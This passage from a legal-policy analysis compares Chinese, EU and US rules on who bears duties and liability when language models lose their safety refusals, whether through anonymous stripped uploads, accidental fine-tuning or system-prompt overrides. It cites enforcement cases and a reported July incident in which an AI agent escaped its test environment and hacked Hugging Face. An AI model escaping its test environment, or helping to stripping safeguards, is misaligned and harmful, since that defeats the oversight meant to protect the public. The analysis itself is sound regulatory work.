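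### What EU and US law ask of a host

In the EU, the Digital Services Act governs sites that store what other people upload. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act promptly to keep that protection. No authority can require it to monitor everything. It must give people a way to report illegal content and tell uploaders why it has removed something.

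All this depends on the content being illegal, and a stripped language model usually isn't. The AI Act rarely makes a modifier like the programmer responsible for the model, and it does not require modifiers to preserve refusals. A visitor could therefore report the programmer's upload in detail without obliging Hugging Face to do anything. The position is clearer for a model built to produce child sexual abuse material, because other laws already prohibit that.

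The Digital Services Act also requires sites to apply their own rules diligently and objectively. An uploader whose model was removed while near-identical ones stayed online could cite this requirement to challenge the decision. Critics might also argue that a site isn't being diligent if it bans tools for cyberattacks but ignores models advertised for that purpose. Either argument would put pressure on Hugging Face to explain how it decides which models to remove, which it has so far declined to do.

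American law requires less of hosting sites. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the European rule, it generally protects a site even if the site knows about the problem and leaves the content up. It also protects a site that removes material in good faith, so Hugging Face could delete all 6,500 models without much legal risk.

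No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as "information" under Section 230. They probably do, since they are files that a user uploads. The neighbour's lawyer might argue that a model is a defective product rather than speech, and some courts have allowed claims about a site's own design to proceed. The protection would be much weaker if the site also ran the stripped model for its visitors, because the site would then have helped produce the instructions.

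Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. Under copyright law, a site that wants protection from damages must remove infringing material after a valid complaint. An original developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards could therefore complain to Hugging Face that a stripped copy infringes its copyright in the weights. To get the model back online, a pseudonymous modifier would have to reveal their real name and address and agree that an American court could hear the case. The developer would then have 14 business days to sue. This method is untested against stripped models and would fail if copyright does not cover weights.

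## Six cases of safeguard removal under Chinese, EU and US rules

A model can lose its safeguards in several ways, and the law may treat them differently even if the resulting chatbots give the same answers. The table below compares six cases. It assumes any retraining stayed far below the EU's one-third threshold and someone later suffers an injury like the poisoned neighbour's. For the EU, it also assumes the product went on sale after December 9, 2026, when the new liability rules begin to apply.

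T means that the text of a law or bill settles the answer, including where it plainly imposes no duty. C means that a court has settled the answer, and I means that the answer is a matter of interpretation. The column for current US law covers negligence claims as well as statutes. It includes one rule for companion apps, whose chatbots imitate a friend or partner. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required the apps' operators to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm.

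| Situation | China | EU | US law in force | US proposals | Is the payer easy to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous person publishes a stripped copy of an open-weight model | Duties: nobody (I). Pays: the uploader, if at fault (I) | Duties: the original developer, if the model has systemic risk (T), though perhaps not for altered copies (I). Pays: the uploader, if at fault, or possibly the original developer (I) | Duties: the original developer, if it is a frontier developer (T), though perhaps not for altered copies (I). Pays: the uploader, if careless (I) | Pays: the original developer, if the harm is catastrophic (T) or the model was defective (I) | Uploader: rarely. Original developer: yes |
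| A company sells access to a stripped model | Duties: the company, if it serves the mainland public (T). Pays: the company, if at fault (I) | Duties: the company, mainly to label the chatbot and its output (T). Pays: the company, if the product counts as defective (I) | Duties: nobody in general, but companion apps in California need a self-harm protocol (T). Pays: the company, if careless (I) | Pays: the company and possibly the original developer (I) | Usually, unless it hides its owners or operates from abroad |
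| A business loses refusals by accident while fine-tuning a customer-service chatbot | Duties: the business (T), including a refusal test if it has to file (I). Pays: the business, if at fault (I) | Duties: the business, mainly to label the chatbot and its output (T). Pays: the business, even if it was careful, if the product counts as defective (I) | Duties: nobody (T). Pays: the business, if careless, or the original developer, if it should have warned (I) | Pays: the original developer and possibly the business (I) | Yes |
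| A customer strips a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service | Duties: the customer, if it serves the mainland public (T), and probably the developer (I). Pays: either, if at fault (I) | Duties: the developer, probably as provider of the altered model (I). Pays: a customer that sells the chatbot, and probably the developer (I) | Duties: the developer, if it is a frontier developer (T), perhaps including an incident report (I). Pays: the customer, or the developer if its checks were careless (I) | Pays: the developer and the customer (I) | Developer: yes. Customer: usually, through its account |
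| A chatbot operator overrides restrictions without retraining | Duties: the operator (T). Criminal responsibility for obscene output: the operator (C). Pays: the operator, if at fault (I) | Duties: the operator, mainly to label the chatbot and its output (T). Pays: the operator, if the product counts as defective (I) | Duties: nobody in general, with the same exception for companion apps (T). Pays: the operator, if careless (I) | Pays: the operator, if it deliberately misused the model (I) | Usually |
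| A company removes politically required refusals | Duties: the company, if it serves the mainland public (T). Pays: nobody, unless the change injures someone (I) | Duties: nobody has to keep such refusals (T). Pays: nobody, unless other refusals weakened too and someone was hurt (I) | Same as the EU | None of the bills protects such refusals (T) | Yes |

### The anonymous upload

China's rules do not apply to people who run stripped models at home. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that several accounts on X described using such models to generate pornography. If one of those users poisoned somebody with a model's help, a Chinese regulator would have no provider to give orders to.

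In the EU, the Commission's guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modified model when the changes are too small to make the modifier a provider. The law firm Orrick interprets this gap as leaving responsibility with the original developer. But the AI Act does not require a modifier to tell the original developer anything, so Orrick advises developers to write contracts that oblige customers to report modifications, allow audits and reimburse any fines the customer causes.

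Such a contract could work with a bank that licenses a model, but not with the programmer, who never negotiated with anyone and would ignore a request for an audit. The developer could also lose its exemption from the documentation duties if it added these terms to an open licence. The Commission does allow open licences to include safety terms that reasonably restrict use in especially risky areas. A ban on using the model for weapons would probably qualify, but a ban on removing refusals is more doubtful because it restricts how people modify the model, not only how they use it.

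Most of the well-known stripped copies come from models too small to fall under the American state laws. According to Gluck's comparison, California's SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models. New York has no equivalent provision. New York's act also gives private individuals no right to sue, according to the comparison, so the neighbour could not sue under it if a developer breached it.

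The neighbour would have a reasonable negligence claim against the programmer in China, the EU and the US, because the programmer deliberately removed a safeguard and gave the modified model to strangers. Collecting any money from him would be difficult. The original developer is easy to find and has plenty of money, but it also has the best defences, at least until an American legislature adopts something like the Future of Life Institute's proposals.

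### The business that never noticed

A company that accidentally weakens its customer-service chatbot's safeguards through fine-tuning is easy to find, probably has insurance, and has good reason to cooperate with a regulator. But neither the EU nor the United States generally requires it to check whether the chatbot still refuses dangerous requests.

Legal advice on the AI Act could give the company false confidence. CMS recommends that companies in this position record why their changes fall short of making them model providers. For most companies, the easiest evidence is a calculation showing that they used very little computing. That calculation doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, so a company could have impeccable compliance records for a chatbot that explains how to make poison gas.

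China's refusal test would probably reveal the problem before launch. But a company whose chatbot only handles parcel returns could fairly argue that the chatbot cannot sway public opinion and so does not have to be filed. Even then, the company would have to deal with any illegal output it found.

The EU is strictest on compensation. Its product liability rules can make the company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the company bears the cost of skipping a test that the AI Act didn't require. This gives it a good financial reason to test, but only if it knows that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

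An American court would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested. Suppose a before-and-after comparison costs $500 and the likely injury costs $1 million. Under Judge Hand's formula, skipping the comparison is careless if running it would have reduced the chance of that injury by more than 1 in 2,000. The neighbour's lawyer could cite research from 2023 onwards to show that the danger was real. The company could answer that nobody selling parcel-return chatbots had heard of that research, and that the original developer should have mentioned it.

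### Fine-tuning and prompting can have the same effect

Two hypothetical firms use the same closed frontier model. One strips its refusals by uploading ten examples to the developer's fine-tuning service. The other leaves the weights unchanged and writes a system prompt that overrides its restrictions. Each firm's chatbot then gives a subscriber the same instructions for a fatal poisoning.

Under the American state laws, the developer may have to report the first death because it resulted from an unauthorised modification. It probably does not have to report the second, because nobody accessed or modified the weights and one death is far too few to count as a catastrophe. This distinction makes little sense if reporting is meant to reveal when safeguards fail.

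EU rules have a similar oddity in how they treat fine-tuning and system prompts. Fine-tuning could count as a significant change to the model, although it usually won't. A system prompt involves no training, so the operator is only the provider of a chatbot built on an unchanged model. The technique matters much less for product liability, because the neighbour's claim concerns what the finished product does.

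Chinese regulators don't have to distinguish between the techniques, because the operator answers for the output either way. The criminal courts had more difficulty in the Alien Chat case, whose developers had rewritten a system prompt. 刘 reports that police first opened an investigation into illegal use of information networks. Police and prosecutors then changed the combination of offences at almost every stage before the trial, and both courts changed it again.

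### Who has faced enforcement

No regulator or court in China or the United States is known to have acted against someone merely for publishing a language model stripped of its safeguards, or against an original developer because a stranger had stripped its model. The nearest cases concern businesses that ran altered or poorly controlled models for paying customers, mostly to make sexual images.

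The clearest American example began in August 2024, when San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of clothed people into realistic nudes. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. According to KQED's *San Francisco Takes on Makers of AI-Generated ‘Deepfake’ Pornography in Landmark Lawsuit* (2024), the city said in its complaint that the sites relied on open-source models, and that older releases and fine-tuned pornographic versions stay in circulation even after the original developers add safeguards to new ones. The city nevertheless sued only the people and companies operating the sites.

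In May 2025 a court approved the first settlement. Briver LLC, which had run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. Its sites had let users make sexual images of children as well as adults. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) blames "bad actors" for training open models on pornography and child abuse material, but does not specify whether Briver did any of the training itself. The city did not need to prove that it had, because City Attorney Chiu relied on laws against deepfake and child pornography and on California's law against unfair business practices, none of which depends on who changed the weights.

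The case also shows that even a company that sells access openly can be hard to find. The original complaint listed 50 unnamed defendants, along with companies in the United States, England and Estonia. The city had identified more of the owners by March 2025. But Chiu said in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that his office had still not delivered the legal papers to one defendant. Eight had received them, and two of those had settled. He expected default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who don't respond, against at least three others. The most tangible result was that 11 sites had gone offline, at least in California, partly because some domain registrars had cooperated.

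China has used both criminal law, in the Shanghai and Yuyao convictions, and administrative law. MLex (2025) reported that the internet regulator in Chongqing had penalised an AI platform whose chat function produced prohibited material. The regulator found that the operator had not set up the required security and moderation systems, ordered it to correct the problems by a deadline, and formally warned the staff responsible. MLex's summary does not suggest that anyone had stripped the model, but the regulator would not have had to prove that, because the lack of moderation was itself a violation. A company that removed politically required refusals could face the same kind of order.

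Chinese courts sometimes hold the user liable instead. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a Beijing ruling against a user who published AI-generated videos making false claims about a dead livestreaming host. The host's agency sued, and the user had to apologise and pay compensation. That approach works when the harmful act is a public post, but in the poisoning case the neighbour already knows who did it and needs a defendant who can pay.

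The EU has had little time to enforce its most relevant rule, the ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). National authorities do much of the enforcement, but 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for this (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

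Even a well-equipped authority may struggle with the same kind of defendant as San Francisco did. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, who were linked to deepfake pornography in some way. For 22 of the 50, the link was a "gateway" page that placed an image-generation tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover gateway pages and misuse of open-weight models, which would be a way to reach people who supply these sites without running them.

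Original developers have faced lawsuits in the United States, but over their own products. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies, alleging that they had built a "spicy mode" into the Grok chatbot to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). The same month, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which one of its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and wants a court to change the company's practices and take any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

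A state could try a similar nuisance claim against a company that published weights knowing that people would strip the safeguards. The state would not have to wait for an injured person to sue. But OpenAI was running the agent that escaped, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model has no control over the altered copy. American courts have also often refused to apply nuisance law to makers of lawful products, such as guns, that other people misuse.

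### Where the gap is widest

Broadly, the anonymous upload leaves the widest gap, and China deals best with a company selling access to a stripped model, because its rules attach duties to providing a service to the public. Each of these conclusions needs a qualification.

Chinese rules leave the largest gap when someone uploads a stripped model anonymously, because probably nobody has a regulatory duty. The EU and the three American states with frontier laws place duties on the developers of the most capable models, but for most of the stripped copies people download, their rules do little more than China's.

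The accidental loss of refusals may deserve attention before deliberate removal does. A legislature cannot easily enforce rules against a pseudonymous programmer, but it could require an identifiable business to run a cheap test and keep the results. Neither the EU nor the United States imposes that duty, and lawmakers could add it without solving any of the harder problems.

For companies that sell access to a model, China's rules protect people best before harm occurs, because its tests apply regardless of who removed the refusals. The EU requires much less in advance but makes it easier for the injured neighbour to get compensation, since they don't have to prove fault. The strongest protection would combine the EU's liability rules with China's tests, limited to a narrower list of risks.

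China's advantage also depends on where the customers are. The group convicted in Yuyao ran its service on a platform outside China, so the Interim Measures may not have applied to it. Criminal law still applied because the people who built the service were in China. If they had worked from another country and served only foreign customers, Chinese regulators would have had little interest in them and no practical way to stop them.

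### A Chinese model, an American modifier and a European victim

In 2026 a start-up in Palo Alto, California, launched a model built on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, "minus many of the usual safeguards", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The start-up promotes it for offensive cybersecurity work and other testing that most models refuse to do. Suppose that a small firm in Lisbon pays for API access, builds a general chatbot on the model and sells subscriptions in Portugal, and that one subscriber uses the chatbot to poison a neighbour.

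Chinese law imposes almost no duties in this case. The Interim Measures do not cover the weights that Zhipu publishes for foreigners, and neither the start-up nor the Lisbon firm has customers in mainland China.

EU law applies to Zhipu because publishing weights in a public repository counts as placing a model on the EU market. If GLM-5.3 has systemic risk, Zhipu must also meet the safety duties and appoint a representative in the EU. Given the model's hacking abilities, the Commission could plausibly designate it as having systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could fine Zhipu for a breach, but collecting the fine would be difficult if the company kept few assets in Europe, and a fine would not remove the start-up's copy of the model.

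The start-up's position under the AI Act is unclear. The Act applies if the start-up supplies European customers, even though it is based outside the EU. Removing safeguards would have taken far too little computing to meet the one-third test. If the start-up sells only API access, with no chat interface or other application, it could also argue that it supplies a model and not an AI system. It would then have no duties as the provider of either.

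The Commission could argue that stripping a model with such strong hacking abilities significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. It could also point out that the start-up sells the model under its own name, which Orrick treats as a possible exception to the rule that small changes leave responsibility with the original provider. If either argument succeeded, and GLM-5.3 had systemic risk, the start-up would have to assess and reduce the risks it had increased. It could hardly do so without restoring some of the safeguards its customers pay to avoid.

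The Lisbon firm is clearly the provider of an AI system, with labelling duties but no duty to check the model's refusals. Its duties would be the same if it had downloaded a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 from an anonymous uploader instead of using the middleman's API.

American regulators have little power over the start-up either. On the better reading of SB 53, it is not a frontier developer, because it did not use 10²⁶ FLOP itself. California could sue under its law on unfair business practices, as San Francisco did, but the city's lawsuit relied on clear violations of pornography laws. Selling a model that answers dangerous questions breaks no comparable law, particularly when security professionals have lawful uses for it. Zhipu could be a frontier developer if GLM-5.3 or another of its models passed the computing threshold, but, as Gluck points out, New York's act covers only models developed,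 deployed or operated at least partly in that state.

The neighbour has a better chance of compensation than this patchwork suggests. Under the EU's product liability rules, the Lisbon firm counts as the chatbot's manufacturer, so the neighbour can sue it at home without proving carelessness. The neighbour can also sue the start-up as the maker of a defective component. The start-up cannot use the exclusion for free software because it supplied the model commercially. If the Lisbon firm pays, it can try to recover part of the money from the start-up, unless it waived that right in their contract.

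California's courts generally enforce foreign judgments that award compensation, but not foreign fines. With a judgment from a Portuguese court, the neighbour could therefore have a better chance than the Commission of getting money from the Palo Alto start-up. The neighbour could also sue for negligence in California, though the court would first have to decide whether to apply Californian or Portuguese law.

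The American proposals would have only a limited effect on this result. The AI LEAD Act would make an American company pay when victims cannot recover damages from a foreign developer, but it is unclear whether a victim injured in Portugal could rely on it. If a stripped copy contributed to a catastrophe in the United States, the ARCH Act could make Zhipu liable for all the harm and exempt the start-up, which is probably not a frontier developer. Victims would then have a strict liability claim against Zhipu in Beijing, but would still have to prove negligence against the California start-up that removed the safeguards.
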